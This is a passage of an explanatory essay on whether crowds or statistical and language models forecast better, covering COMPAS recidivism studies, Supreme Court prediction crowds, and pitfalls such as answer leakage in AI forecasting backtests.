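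In *A Comparison of Small Crowd Selection Methods*, Olsson and Loveday (2015) tried ten ways of choosing small crowds from surveys of professional economists in the US and the euro area. Averaged over 30 combinations of region, period, economic variable and time horizon, small crowds chosen by ranking people on their whole past record had 1.01 times the squared error of the full crowd, while those chosen by ranking people on the last four quarters had 0.84 times.

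Their best method, which started with everyone and removed people one at a time, gave 0.74. This probably slightly overstates how well it performs, because they reported their main results for the length of past record that had worked best.

Noisy records were more useful for deciding whom to include than for setting exact weights. When Olsson and Loveday chose people by their contribution in the previous quarter, equal weights gave 0.89 times the full crowd's error and contribution weights gave 0.96 times. After they trimmed the group further, equal weights gave 0.78 times the full crowd's error and contribution weights gave 1.22 times.

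Selecting forecasters also works only if some of them are skilled. In Budescu and Chen's second study, the best crowd for forecasting euro-area inflation had six members, though they found that number only in hindsight. Crowds of fewer than three did worse than the plain mean. For economic growth, both the plain mean and the weighted mean did worse than spreading the probability evenly over all possible ranges.

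### Ranking the baselines

Several baselines can be compared on the same 136 questions from the tournament's fourth season. Atanasov and colleagues compared about 400 ordinary forecasters with 122 superforecasters in the market, and another 430 ordinary forecasters with 139 superforecasters in team polls. The market now used the automated design, and the Brier scores are again on the 0-to-2 scale.

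| Crowd forecast | Ordinary forecasters | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Simple mean of team polls | 0.228 | 0.166 |
| Market price | 0.215 | 0.173 |
| Weighted and extremized team polls | 0.203 | 0.156 |

The superforecasters' crowd forecast was 20% to 27% better than the ordinary teams' under every aggregation rule, though it came from a third as many people. A simple mean of the forecasts from just two superforecaster teams, 24 to 28 people in total, was better than the full algorithm applied to all the ordinary teams. The superforecasters were not assigned at random, so the reason for their lead is uncertain, but their forecast is still harder for a model to beat.

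The full algorithm used only the most recent forecasts and gave the most accurate forecaster 13 to 16 times the weight of the median forecaster. It improved on the simple mean by 11% for ordinary forecasters and 6% for superforecasters. Extremizing could not have closed the gap between the two groups. They were about equally well calibrated, but the superforecasters were better at telling likely events from unlikely ones, and extremizing can't improve that because it doesn't change the order of the forecasts.

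The evidence does not support a firm ranking of markets against weighted polls. The difference in the table is not statistically significant, and extremizing the superforecasters' market price with *a* = 1.32 improved its score from 0.173 to 0.161, close to the best poll. The project did not report a score for majority votes, but they would probably come last, because rounding a reasonably calibrated forecast to 0 or 1 worsens its expected Brier score.

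The baselines that researchers now use most, such as the Metaculus median or the Polymarket price, are harder to rank because they come from different people and questions, and the project's markets used play money. The superforecaster median, which ForecastBench uses as a human benchmark, is likely to be hard to beat.

A model that scored 10% better than the simple mean of ordinary forecasters on these 136 questions would have a Brier score of 0.205. It would beat the ordinary forecasters' market and roughly tie their weighted poll, but lose to the superforecasters under all three rules.

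## Majority votes against statistical models in the courts

Court records contain the answers to thousands of yes-or-no questions, such as whether a defendant was arrested again or which side won an appeal. Researchers have used these records in two well-known comparisons of majority votes and statistical models, one on reoffending in Florida and the other on US Supreme Court rulings.

### Twenty strangers against COMPAS

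Many US judges and parole boards see a risk score before they decide whether to release someone. One of the most widely used scoring programs is COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions), owned by the company Equivant. According to *Understanding risk with FOTRES?*, defendants answer 137 questions, including how many of their friends take illegal drugs, and the program gives them a score from 1 to 10, where 1 to 4 is low risk, 5 to 7 is medium and 8 to 10 is high. By 2018 COMPAS had assessed more than a million offenders, according to Dartmouth's *Court Software May Be No More Accurate than Web Survey Takers* (2018).

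In 2018 Julia Dressel and Hany Farid of Dartmouth College compared COMPAS with ordinary people recruited online. They started from records of 7,214 defendants in Broward County, Florida, and drew 1,000 at random. Bansak (2018), in *Can nonexperts really emulate statistical learning methods?*, reanalysed their data and sets out the design:

- Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk read a short description of a defendant, covering age, sex, the current charge and past crimes.
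- They answered yes or no to whether the person would commit another crime within two years, and then learned whether they were right.
- Each worker judged 50 defendants, and each defendant got 20 votes, so 400 people took part.
- A second group did the same task but also saw the defendant's race.

Nobody can observe every crime, so a new arrest counts as reoffending in the data. About 48% of the 1,000 defendants were arrested again, which means always answering no would have been right about 52% of the time.

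| Forecaster | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Average participant | 62% |
| COMPAS | 65% |
| Majority of 20 participants | 67% |
| Formula using age and number of past convictions | 67% |

COMPAS was more accurate than the average participant by a statistically significant margin. It was slightly less accurate than the majority vote, correctly classifying about 18 fewer defendants per 1,000, but this difference was not statistically significant.

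Newspapers reported that random people could match the software. Holsinger, Lowenkamp and colleagues, who specialize in risk assessment, gave the opposite reading in the subtitle of *A Rejoinder to Dressel and Farid*, which described the algorithm as more accurate than humans and as good as a group of 20. Both accounts fit the same results because the newspapers were describing the crowd, while the subtitle mostly described its average member.

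Individual participants scored from 38% to 80%. Much of this range is probably luck, though Bansak takes it as a warning against relying on any one person. If each of the 400 had a 62% chance of being right about each defendant, their scores over 50 defendants would have a standard deviation of 7 percentage points, and the luckiest person would score slightly above 80%. The best score is therefore no evidence that anyone had unusual skill. The worst score is harder to explain by chance, and may have come from someone who wasn't trying.

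The formula with two inputs matched COMPAS, which uses far more. In Route Fifty's *A Popular Algorithm Is No Better at Predicting Crimes Than Random People* (2018), Farid calls it "kind of obvious" that a young defendant with many past convictions is a high risk. Dressel and Farid also tried more complicated algorithms, but none improved on the simple one. A formula with seven inputs was right 66.6% of the time, according to Chicago Policy Review's *Can an Algorithm Identify Repeat Offenders?*. Another team, led by Cynthia Rudin of Duke University, had already matched COMPAS with a few rules based on age, sex and past convictions. The two-input model has since become a standard comparison for this crowd, and *The hybrid confirmation tree* (2026) uses one with the same 20,000 human judgments.

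### Why 20 votes added only five points

Condorcet's formula predicts a much better majority. If 20 independent voters are each right 62% of the time, and a coin flip settles any 10–10 tie, the chance that the group is right is

If 20 people each have a 62% chance of making a correct yes-or-no forecast, their votes are independent, and a coin flip settles ties, the majority has about an 86% chance of being right. This is the sum of C(20, *k*) × 0.62ᵏ × 0.38²⁰⁻ᵏ over *k* from 11 to 20, plus ½ × C(20, 10) × 0.62¹⁰ × 0.38¹⁰ for ties.

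The actual majority was right 67% of the time. A majority vote among three independent voters with the same individual accuracy would have been right 67.7% of the time, so the crowd's effective size, measured by majority accuracy, was slightly under three.

The participants worked alone, but everyone who judged a given defendant read the same few facts, so their errors were correlated. Nearly all of them would expect a 19-year-old with a long record to reoffend, for example, and nearly all would be wrong if that person did not.

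The statistical models' results suggest roughly how much anyone could have learned from those descriptions. Bansak trained a logistic regression, which adds up weighted inputs and converts the total to a probability, and boosted trees, a more flexible method. Each learned from more than 6,000 other defendants, and neither got much above 70%. The majority's 67% was therefore close to the best these methods could do with this information, so 86% was not a realistic target.

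This also limits what the near tie with COMPAS can show. When a few facts leave most of the outcome unexplained, good and mediocre forecasters have similar accuracy, and telling them apart takes a very large number of cases.

### Errors by race

COMPAS was already controversial when Dressel and Farid tested it. *Algorithmic fairness* recounts that in 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that, among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS had wrongly classed black defendants as higher risk nearly twice as often as white defendants. Among those who did reoffend, it had wrongly classed white defendants as low risk almost twice as often as black defendants.

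The human crowd's errors differed by race in much the same way as those of COMPAS. Pacific Standard's *Does Big Data Belong in Courtrooms?* reports that, for both, the false-positive rate (the share of people who did not reoffend that were predicted to) was close to 40% for black defendants and below 30% for white defendants.

Telling participants the defendant's race barely changed the results. The majority's accuracy was 67.0% without race and 66.5% with it, and its overall false-positive rate was 32% either way. So the difference between the groups did not depend on participants seeing a defendant's race.

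A gap like this can appear even if a forecaster's probabilities are equally well calibrated for both groups. Suppose that some defendants have a 60% chance of rearrest and the rest have a 30% chance, and that group A has more high-risk members than group B. A forecaster who knows each defendant's risk answers yes for those at 60% and no for those at 30%.

| Out of 100 people in each group | Group A | Group B |
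|---|---|---|
| Have a 60% risk | 60 | 30 |
| Have a 30% risk | 40 | 70 |
| False positives, among those with no new arrest | 24 of 52 (46%) | 12 of 61 (20%) |
| False negatives, among those with a new arrest | 12 of 48 (25%) | 21 of 39 (54%) |

The forecaster applies the same cutoff to everyone, and a stated risk of 60% means the same thing in both groups, yet the false-positive rate is more than twice as high in group A. Bansak notes that different cutoffs for the two groups could equalise these rates, but whether that would be ethical or even legal is a separate question. A majority vote among people has the same problem as an algorithm, so replacing one with the other would not remove it.

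The arithmetic doesn't show that the data are fair, because arrests depend on where the police look as well as on who commits crimes. Dressel and Farid pointed out that black people in the US are almost four times as likely as white people to be arrested for drug offences. Both the crowd and COMPAS were scored on predicting arrests, so a forecaster could score better by learning patterns in policing.

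### Scoring the vote as a probability

Bansak mainly objected that Dressel and Farid had relied on measures that don't show what statistical models do well. A court might release low-risk defendants, supervise medium-risk ones and detain only those at high risk, and it needs reliable probabilities to set the boundaries between these groups. Bansak therefore treated the share of the 20 participants who voted yes as the crowd's probability and compared its scores with those of the two models. The ranges below are 95% intervals from training each model 1,000 times on resampled data and testing it on the defendants the crowd had judged.

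| Measure | Crowd of 20 | Logistic regression | Boosted trees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 67.0% | 67.2–69.4% | 67.2–69.7% |
| AUC | 0.709 | 0.735–0.742 | 0.730–0.748 |
| Brier score | 0.240 | 0.209–0.211 | 0.203–0.210 |
| Logarithmic score | −0.669 | −0.612 to −0.607 | −0.611 to −0.595 |
| False-positive rate | 32% | 16–24% | 22–28% |
| False-negative rate | 34% | 41–51% | 36–42% |

The crowd is slightly less accurate than the models. These intervals don't account for chance in which 1,000 defendants Dressel and Farid sampled. When Bansak also varied the defendants, the intervals for accuracy and AUC widened enough to include the crowd's results, but the intervals for the Brier and logarithmic scores still did not.

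The crowd's Brier score of 0.240 was poor. Ignoring the descriptions and giving every defendant the base rate of 48% would have scored 0.250, which is only slightly worse. The vote shares still ranked defendants by risk reasonably well, with an AUC of 0.709.

The two results are compatible because the share of yes votes measures how many participants expect a defendant to reoffend, not how likely they think it is. If all 20 participants think a defendant has a 60% chance of reoffending, all 20 vote yes and the share is 100%. Bansak found that the crowd's shares were often close to 0% or 100%, while the models' predictions rarely were, and that outcomes were much less certain than the shares implied. Bansak acknowledges that Dressel and Farid never claimed the shares were probabilities.

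Most of the crowd's deficit would disappear if someone simply moved the shares towards 0.5, the reverse of extremizing. The published figures are enough to work this out. Let *s* be the share voting yes on a defendant and *o* the outcome. The proportion of voters who are right about that defendant is 0.5 + 2(*s* − 0.5)(*o* − 0.5). It averages 0.62, so (*s* − 0.5)(*o* − 0.5) averages 0.06. The Brier score is

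average of (*s* − 0.5)² − 2 × 0.06 + 0.25 = 0.240,

so (*s* − 0.5)² averages 0.11. Now replace each share with 0.5 + *c*(*s* − 0.5), where *c* is between 0 and 1. The Brier score becomes

0.11*c*² − 0.12*c* + 0.25,

which is lowest at a *c* of about 0.55, where it equals 0.217. Moving every share nearly halfway to 0.5 would therefore have closed about three-quarters of the gap to the logistic regression, without changing a single vote.

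Choosing the best value of *c* after the fact somewhat favors the crowd. But the models' probabilities were calibrated on thousands of past outcomes, and the vote shares had no such adjustment. Shrinking can't close the gap in AUC, because the crowd's AUC stays at 0.709 whatever *c* is. The models were better at telling risky defendants from safe ones, though by much less than the raw Brier scores suggest.

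The last two rows of Bansak's table show that the crowd and the logistic regression also differed in the kinds of errors they made, which accuracy does not measure. The regression wrongly flagged fewer people who went on to have no new arrest, but missed more of those who did have one. Someone who mainly wants to avoid jailing harmless people would prefer the model at this cutoff, and someone who mainly wants to prevent crime might prefer the crowd. Either could also move the model's cutoff, as Bansak points out, and get a different balance of errors with slightly lower accuracy.

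### What helped people keep up

Holsinger and colleagues argued that Dressel and Farid had given their participants several advantages. The descriptions contained only facts known to predict reoffending, whereas judges also hear much that may be irrelevant, such as details about the defendant's family and the victim's statement. Participants learned after each answer whether they had been right, which judges rarely do. They were paid $1, plus a $5 bonus if they got more than 65% right. The task was also advertised as "Predicting Crime", which may have attracted people who knew something about the subject.

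Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020), in *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, tested some of these points in experiments with 645 people. They used the same 1,000 Florida defendants, first with any rearrest as the outcome and then with rearrest for a violent crime. They added two data sets from other states on people under supervision or on probation, with scores from an older risk tool, the Level of Service Inventory–Revised (LSI-R). Participants gave probabilities instead of yes-or-no answers and were repeatedly told the base rate. Lin and colleagues randomly chose which participants got feedback.

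The figures below show accuracy on the Florida defendants. For people who got feedback, they cover only the last 10 of their 50 answers, after they'd had a chance to learn.

| Outcome | People, no feedback | People, feedback | COMPAS | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any rearrest (base rate 48%) | 62% | 64% | 65% | 68% |
| Violent rearrest (base rate 11%) | 60% | 83% | 89% | 89% |

The first row repeats Dressel and Farid's result and weakens the objection about feedback. Feedback made a difference of only two points on the original task, so it can't be the main reason people did nearly as well as COMPAS there.

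For violent crime, feedback raised accuracy by 23 percentage points. People who got no feedback predicted that far too many defendants would reoffend, even though they had been told that only 11% would. Those who got feedback saw one "no" after another and gradually answered yes less often. They had mostly learned the base rate by experience. Giving judges such feedback would be hard because they may never hear what became of the people they released, though Lin and colleagues suggest recording judges' estimates and later showing them the outcomes.

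A logistic regression learns the base rate from its training data. This helps little when the base rate is near 50%, but when it is 11%, the model can reach 89% accuracy by predicting "no" for every defendant. Neither COMPAS nor the regression did noticeably better than that. The accuracy figures for violent crime are therefore evidence that people overestimated the risk, but not that the algorithms could identify the dangerous defendants.

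Lin and colleagues compared how well people and algorithms ranked defendants in the two LSI-R data sets. Some participants saw a short description with age, sex and number of past arrests. Others saw a longer one with a sentence on each of ten risk factors, such as employment, friends and drinking. With the short description, people without feedback ranked defendants about as well as a regression given the same facts. The longer description improved the regression's rankings but not people's.

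The next table shows the percentage of each group's reoffenders who were in the half that a forecaster rated riskiest. Picking half at random would find 50%.

| Data set, with the longer descriptions | People | LSI-R | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate 29% | 57% | 62% | 66% |
| Base rate 9% | 58% | 74% | 80% |

People performed about the same with either description, so the extra facts neither confused nor helped them. People can easily weigh two strong clues by intuition. It is harder to work out how much a drinking problem should count when the person also has a steady job and a long record, but regression does that kind of calculation well. Lin and colleagues suspect that people would find real case files harder still, because even the longer descriptions contained only relevant facts.

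Lin and colleagues averaged the performance of single participants and did not combine their answers, so the experiments show when an algorithm beats a person but not when it beats a majority. A majority could be much more accurate than its members. Suppose each participant without feedback had answered yes for a random 37% of the defendants in the violent-crime task. Individual accuracy would be 60%, as observed, but the majority of a large enough panel would answer no for every defendant and be right 89% of the time. If all the participants had instead answered yes for the same 37%, the majority would also be right only 60% of the time.

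A majority that reached 89% in this way would look as good as COMPAS even though its members were guessing, just as the forecaster who always said "no tornado" could be highly accurate without any skill.

### Language models on reoffending

A few researchers have tried language models on this kind of question. In *From Text to Trust* (2025), GPT-4 predicted reoffending correctly in 56% of cases, less often than a random forest, a statistical model that combines many decision trees. GPT-4 dates from 2023, and the random forest had the advantage of training on similar cases, so the result is weak evidence of what newer systems could achieve.

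A more capable language model would probably do little better on the original Florida descriptions, because the facts they contain limit accuracy. It has more room to improve where the information is richer. *AgenticSimLaw* (2026) has language models hold a simulated juvenile court debate before predicting whether a young offender will be rearrested within three years. Its data come from a long-running national survey that follows people's schooling, work and family life, which is closer to the longer descriptions that Lin and colleagues' participants failed to use.

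### Legal experts against a simple model

The US Supreme Court usually either affirms or reverses a lower court's decision, so each case is a yes-or-no question. The justices agree to hear cases mostly because they suspect the lower court made a mistake. Over 35 terms they reversed 63% of the decisions they reviewed, so a forecaster has to beat the rule of always answering "reverse" to show skill.

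In 2002 two political scientists and two legal scholars set up a contest to predict the Supreme Court's decisions in its coming term. According to Epstein in *Forecasting Supreme Court Decisions*, the political scientists built a statistical model on the assumption that justices' decisions largely follow from politics and the facts of the case. The legal scholars asked lawyers and academics expert in the relevant areas of law for their predictions. Both sides had to commit to their predictions before oral argument, when the justices question the lawyers.

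*The supreme court forecasting project* (Ruger, Kim and colleagues, 2004) compared a statistical model's predictions of Supreme Court decisions with those of experts. The model used only general characteristics of each case, such as its subject and the appeals court it came from, and not the legal arguments. It predicted 75% of the outcomes correctly, while the experts predicted 59%. Both predicted roughly two-thirds of individual justices' votes correctly. The experts did worse on outcomes because they were worse at predicting the justices in the middle, whose votes tend to decide close cases.

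In an average term, always predicting "reverse" would be more accurate than forecasters who are right 59% of the time. But the Court decides only about 60 to 90 cases a term, so the model's 75% accuracy has a standard error of about five percentage points.

The experts' 59%, like the 62% for Dressel and Farid's participants, is an average over individual predictions. If the experts' errors had been independent, a majority vote of three experts would have been right about 63% of the time, and a majority vote of about 13 would have matched the model. Since experts in the same field read the same precedents, a real panel would probably have needed more than 13 members, and might not have matched the model at any size.

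### The FantasySCOTUS crowd

FantasySCOTUS, an online game that started in 2009, provides a much larger crowd. Anyone can join for free and earn points by predicting how each justice will vote, and in some years the winner received $10,000. Katz, Bommarito and Blackman (2017), in *Crowdsourcing accurately and robustly predicts Supreme Court decisions*, analysed six terms of the game, from 2011 to 2017, with 7,284 participants and 425 cases. Counting only each person's final prediction, they had about 140 forecasts for each justice's vote.

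Katz and colleagues tried many aggregation rules. For each case, a rule could use only information available before the decision, including each participant's accuracy on earlier cases.

| Forecast | Cases right |
|---|---|
| Always "reverse" | 64.6% |
| Simple majority of all participants | 66.4% |
| Participant with the best record so far | 65.7% |
| Best record among those with at least five past cases | 72.8% |
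| Average of all 277,201 rules | 74.1% |
| Best of the 277,201 rules | 80.8% |

The simple majority beat the always-reverse rule by only 1.8 points, or about eight cases in six years. Katz and colleagues report an F1 score for each rule, which combines the share of actual reversals that the rule predicted with the share of its predicted reversals that were correct. Together with the accuracy, this score implies that the majority forecast a reversal in about 45% of cases, although the Court reversed in 65%. Its forecasts of reversal were right about 85% of the time, but its forecasts that the Court would affirm were right only about half the time.

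Some of this shortfall arose when Katz and colleagues turned votes into case outcomes. For individual justices' votes, the same calculation gives 58% forecast reversals against 61.5% actual ones, a much smaller gap. Small errors about single votes can add up to a wrong result when the crowd expects a close case.

Following the participant with the best record hardly helped at first, because early in the game that person may have been right on one case out of one. Requiring at least five past cases raised accuracy by seven points. Most participants did not stay long enough to build a meaningful record, and only six of the 7,284 played in all six terms. A simple majority gives someone who tried the game once the same weight as a committed player, which may be why selecting and weighting forecasters mattered more here than among the Good Judgment Project's volunteers.

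### Choosing a rule after the results are in

Katz and colleagues report an accuracy of 80.8% in their abstract, which they describe as the highest known for predicting the Court. The rule that achieved it kept participants who had predicted at least five cases, took the 22 most accurate, and gave somewhat more weight to those with better records. It used only past information at each step, but nobody in 2011 could have known to choose it. Katz and colleagues found it by running all 277,201 rules on the six terms and picking the most accurate.

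Choosing the best-scoring of many rules can overstate a crowd's accuracy. If all 277,201 rules were equally good and would be right 74% of the time in the long run, chance alone would give each rule's score over 425 cases a standard deviation of about 2.1 points. If the scores also varied independently, the best would be about 83%, higher than the actual winner's. The real rules drew on many of the same participants, so their scores rose and fell together and the effect must have been much smaller. But even with the equivalent of just 100 independent rules, the best would be expected to score about 79%.

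The average rule was 74.1% accurate, nearly eight points better than the simple majority, which luck in picking the best rule can't explain. All but eight of the 277,201 rules beat always answering "reverse". Those eight all took a plain vote of the top two participants, which often tied. Katz and colleagues also found that accuracy changed little between neighbouring rules, and that an obvious starting point, such as ten participants with at least ten past cases each, was among the good ones.

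So a sensible estimate for a rule chosen in advance is about 74%, perhaps a little more if chosen well. One could check this by picking the rule that did best on the first three terms and scoring it on the last three, about 200 cases.

### Did the crowd beat the model?

Katz and colleagues concluded that crowds outperform the best-studied algorithms for predicting US Supreme Court decisions. They were referring to their own algorithm, described in *Predicting the Behavior of the Supreme Court of the United States* (Katz, Bommarito and Blackman, 2014). It used a large set of decision trees and only data from before each decision, and it correctly predicted 69.7% of the Court's decisions from 1953 to 2013.

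The simple majority scores about three points below that figure, the average rule about four points above it, and the best rule eleven points above it. Quoting a single row of the table could therefore support either side.

None of these comparisons is very reliable, because the crowd and the algorithm were tested on mostly different cases. The algorithm's six decades of rulings include periods when the Court was harder or easier to predict than it was after 2011. Crowd members could also change their forecasts until the decision came out, so they could use the justices' questions at oral argument, which the experts and the model of 2002 had to predict without. A fair comparison would test the algorithm and a crowd rule chosen in advance on the same 425 cases, with both forecasting on the same date.

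### Language models on court rulings

Recent tests of language models on court decisions are not forecasts in this sense. *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions* (2025) gave three models summaries of real disputes and asked which side should win. GPT-4o agreed with the court 53.9% of the time, Claude 3.5 52.9% and Gemini 1.5 46.4%. The paper gives a margin of error of about one point for each figure, based on 10,000 answers per model. But each model answered the same questions repeatedly, so its answers were not all independent. The true margins are therefore wider, and GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 may have done no better than chance.

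The three models agreed with one another more often than with the court. The paper suggests that the summaries may have tilted each question towards one side, or that the models learned from similar legal texts. Either way, a majority vote of the three would gain little over one of them, for the same reason that combining the votes of 20 people who read the same description gained little in Florida. These models are about two years old and far behind current ones.

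*The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) tested how 32 models would have voted as a justice in 1,749 Supreme Court cases decided since 2006. This measures the models' leanings, and a model that disagrees with a ruling might still have predicted it correctly. The Court had decided most of these cases before the models were trained, so a high rate of agreement could come from leakage, meaning that a model had already read about the outcome. A language model could compete fairly with the FantasySCOTUS crowd only on cases the Court has not yet decided.

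## What counts as beating a crowd

A model can have a lower Brier score than a crowd without being the better forecaster. The comparison is fair only if all of these hold:

- The model and the crowd answer the same questions.
- They forecast on the same date.
- They have access to the same information.
- The model has not learned the outcome from its training data or a search.
- Both sides get the same averaging and recalibration.
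- There are enough questions to rule out luck.

Katz and colleagues compared the FantasySCOTUS crowd with their own algorithm, but the comparison was weak because the two had forecast mostly different cases. The choice of questions also matters, because developers could pick ones that suit their model. *Contra papers claiming superhuman AI forecasting*, a critique by the AI forecasting company FutureSearch, defines a superhuman forecaster as one that consistently outperforms the crowd on many randomly selected questions from a high-quality platform.

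### Matching the date

Crowd forecasts tend to improve as news comes in, so a model that forecasts a week after the crowd has an unfair advantage. FutureSearch found this problem in a 2024 paper by Hsieh and colleagues, who compared April 15 prices on the prediction market Manifold with model forecasts made on an unspecified later date.

In *Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models* (2024), Halawi, Zhang and colleagues built a system that searched the news, used GPT-3.5 to filter and summarise the articles, and used GPT-4 to forecast. They tested it on 914 yes-or-no questions from five forecasting sites, all published after the models' training data ended. They simulated forecasts on up to five dates per question, and on each date the system could retrieve only articles published between the question's opening and that date.

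The gaps between the dates grew over time. The *k*th date came (*d* − 1)^(*k*/5) days after the question opened, where *d* is the number of days from its opening to its official closing date. For a 70-day question, that gives roughly days 2, 5, 13, 30 and 69. Halawi and colleagues dropped any dates that fell after the question resolved.

Spreading the forecast dates between each question's opening and its resolution would have given away some of the answers. A question about whether something will happen by December 31 usually resolves early only if it happens. If the last forecast always came just before the resolution, a last forecast in March would suggest that the answer was yes.

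| | System | Crowd | Weighted average of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier score | 0.179 | 0.149 | 0.146 |
| Accuracy | 71.5% | 77.0% | 77.8% |

Halawi and colleagues concluded that their system performed nearly as well as the crowd. FutureSearch objects that the gap of 0.03 is large, because Halawi and colleagues call a gap of more than 0.02 a large margin elsewhere in their paper. The best model without news scored 0.208, so the system closed about half of the gap between that model and the crowd. The models date from 2023, so the result is now useful mainly as an example of method.

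### Letting the system choose its questions

Halawi and colleagues' system beat the crowd when it answered only if the crowd's forecast was between 0.3 and 0.7, the forecast was made on one of the first three dates, and the search had found at least five relevant articles. On the 22% of forecasts that met all these conditions, the system scored 0.240 and the crowd 0.247 (lower is better).

Halawi and colleagues found the conditions using earlier questions, so they did not pick them to fit the test results. But always forecasting 0.5 scores 0.250, so neither side did much better than an uninformed forecast. The first condition also removed the questions on which the crowd was confident, where it had its largest advantage. If the published scores were simple averages over forecasts, the system would have scored about 0.16 on the other 78% and the crowd about 0.12.

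This supports the narrower claim that the system could help when the crowd was unsure. Someone would have to check the crowd's forecast first to know when to use the system. Halawi and colleagues originally wrote that the system surpassed the crowd "in some settings", but narrowed this to "a certain relaxed setting" in the published version.

### The superhuman claim of 2024

In September 2024 the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, announced a forecasting bot called FiveThirtyNine. Phan, Zeng and colleagues (2024) reported in *Superhuman Automated Forecasting* that it was 87.7% accurate on 177 resolved Metaculus questions, against 87.0% for the crowd, a difference of about one question. They called the bot superhuman because it matched the crowd, and crowds usually forecast better than individuals.

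The bot used GPT-4o, whose training data Phan and colleagues took to end in October 2023, and it searched only for articles published before a set date. Critics soon found problems with both safeguards. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *AI forecasting bots incoming* searched Google for "Israel attack on Iran", the subject of one of the test questions, and excluded anything after October 1, 2023. The first result was dated August 2022 but included updates from April 2024. The commenter later found that the bot's code did check for tags recording when an article was last updated, but doubted that these tags were reliable.

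Danny Halawi pointed out that GPT-4o knew Mike Johnson had become Speaker of the US House of Representatives in late October 2023, an event that was the subject of a Metaculus question in the data. Halawi then ran the bot's code on 324 questions that opened after November 2023. The bot scored 0.195, and the crowd scored 0.141.

Also, according to FutureSearch, the bot beat the crowd only after a post-processing step that Phan and colleagues did not apply to the crowd's forecasts. Halawi's rerun was informal and can't show how much of the original result came from leakage. But a deficit of 0.054 on new questions is strong evidence that this bot did not match the Metaculus crowd.

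### How answers leak into a backtest

In a backtest, a model forecasts questions that have already resolved, as if from an earlier date. This takes hours instead of months, but the outcome can leak to the model in several ways.

Search engines are the most obvious way for later information to reach a model. *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (2026) audited the date filters of Google and DuckDuckGo on nearly 400 resolved questions each. Later information got through in updated articles, links to related stories and pages with the wrong date. *ForecastGym* (2026) measured how much such leaks can affect a score. A Gemini model given date-filtered results from two search services, Tavily and Exa, had Brier scores of 0.137 and 0.080 respectively. Both were far better than the scores of any model or the market in ForecastGym's live tests. Exa's filter removed every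 result dated too late, but let through the 61% of results that had no date.

Stricter filters help. In *OracleProto* (2026), only 1.37% of a sample of 10,000 filtered search results still contained a fact from after the cutoff. That rate is low, but a model may read many results for each question. If it reads 30 and the leaks are spread at random, about a third of its forecasts would draw on at least one leak. Leaks probably improve a much smaller share of forecasts, because they are likely to cluster and many of the leaked facts will not settle the question.

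Even an unedited old article can leak information about later events, because today's search engines select which old articles to show. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* gives the example of a search for "wuhan", restricted to before December 2018, that prominently returned pages about the Wuhan Institute of Virology. Few people outside the field had heard of the institute before the pandemic.

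The choice of questions can also reveal the answer. Suppose someone asked in 2021 whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100, and a researcher in 2025 includes the question in a backtest because it has resolved. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so it can only have resolved no. Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of Halawi and colleagues' questions had resolved early in a similar way. A model can exploit this only if it detects that it is in a backtest. Researchers can avoid the problem by using only questions that could have resolved either way by the time of the test.

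Finally, the model's training data may include the outcome. Developers publish cutoff dates to warn users that a model's information is out of date, and these dates can be wrong by months. Paleka and colleagues recommend treating the model's release date as the only firm limit on how recent its training data can be.

Even a faint memory of the outcome is enough to distort a model's score. Suppose a model would forecast *f* without that memory, but the memory moves its forecast a fraction *w* of the way towards the outcome. Its error is multiplied by 1 − *w*, so its Brier score is multiplied by (1 − *w*)². If the event happens and *f* is 0.4, a *w* of one half moves the forecast to 0.7 and cuts the score from 0.36 to 0.09. Zhang and Stadie (2026) use this formula in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* to show that half of the leaked signal gives three-quarters of the full improvement in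 score.

The standard check for memorised outcomes is to see whether a model does better on questions from before its training cutoff than on later ones. Zhang and Stadie tried a version of this check on five leading models, using only questions that resolved at least 30 days after each model's cutoff. None of the models could have memorised the answers, but four still did significantly better on the earlier of these questions. Models contain more information about the world as it was near the end of their training, and this information becomes outdated.

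Zhang and Stadie suggest two better checks. One looks for a sudden drop in performance at the cutoff, because memory of outcomes stops there while ordinary knowledge fades gradually. The other subtracts the change in performance of a similar model whose training ended before any of the questions resolved. With these checks, they found no significant leakage in five models that had looked suspicious on the simple comparison, although they could have missed small leaks.

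Backtests can therefore be useful, particularly for comparing versions of one system. The safest way to test whether a system has beaten a crowd is still to collect the forecasts before anyone knows the answers.

### A crowd score from other questions

*Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (Lu, 2025) tested 12 models on 464 Metaculus questions from the second half of 2024. OpenAI's o3 had the best score on the main set of 334 questions, at 0.135. Lu concluded that leading models had passed the human crowd but were still far behind experts, though neither claim is secure.

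The crowd's score of 0.149 came from Halawi and colleagues' questions, none of which o3 had answered. Lu acknowledges that Brier scores from different question sets are not directly comparable, but uses them as a rough guide. Although o3 beats the 0.149 score, it would trail the crowd score of 0.121 that Lu also quotes from Karger and colleagues.

The experts were ten strong forecasters whom Metaculus had paid to answer some of the same questions. Lu gives their Brier score as 0.0225, but this is a median, while o3's 0.135 is a mean. A median can hide large mistakes. A forecaster who gives the correct answer a probability of 0.9 on four questions and 0.1 on a fifth has a median score of 0.01 and a mean of 0.17.

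| | Questions | Mean Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| o3, main set | 334 | 0.135 |
| Experts, main set | 157 | 0.157 |
| o3, later set | 130 | 0.138 |
| Experts, later set | 41 | 0.122 |

By mean score, the experts did worse than o3 on the main set and better on the later one. But they answered fewer than half of the questions in each set, and those may have been harder or easier than the rest, so Lu's figures don't establish whether the experts or o3 forecast better. Scoring o3 on just the 157 questions the experts answered would be a much better test.

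Leakage through search is less of a concern here because Lu collected the news for the later set on the day each question opened, and o3 scored about the same on both sets.

### One model against many people

A reader commenting on *How well can large language models predict the future* objects to comparing a single model with the median of many superforecasters, because the median benefits from averaging. The reader thinks it would be fairer to compare one model with one person, or a crowd of models with a crowd of people.

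This is a good objection if the question is whether a model forecasts better than a person, since a model can lose to a crowd and still beat most of its members.

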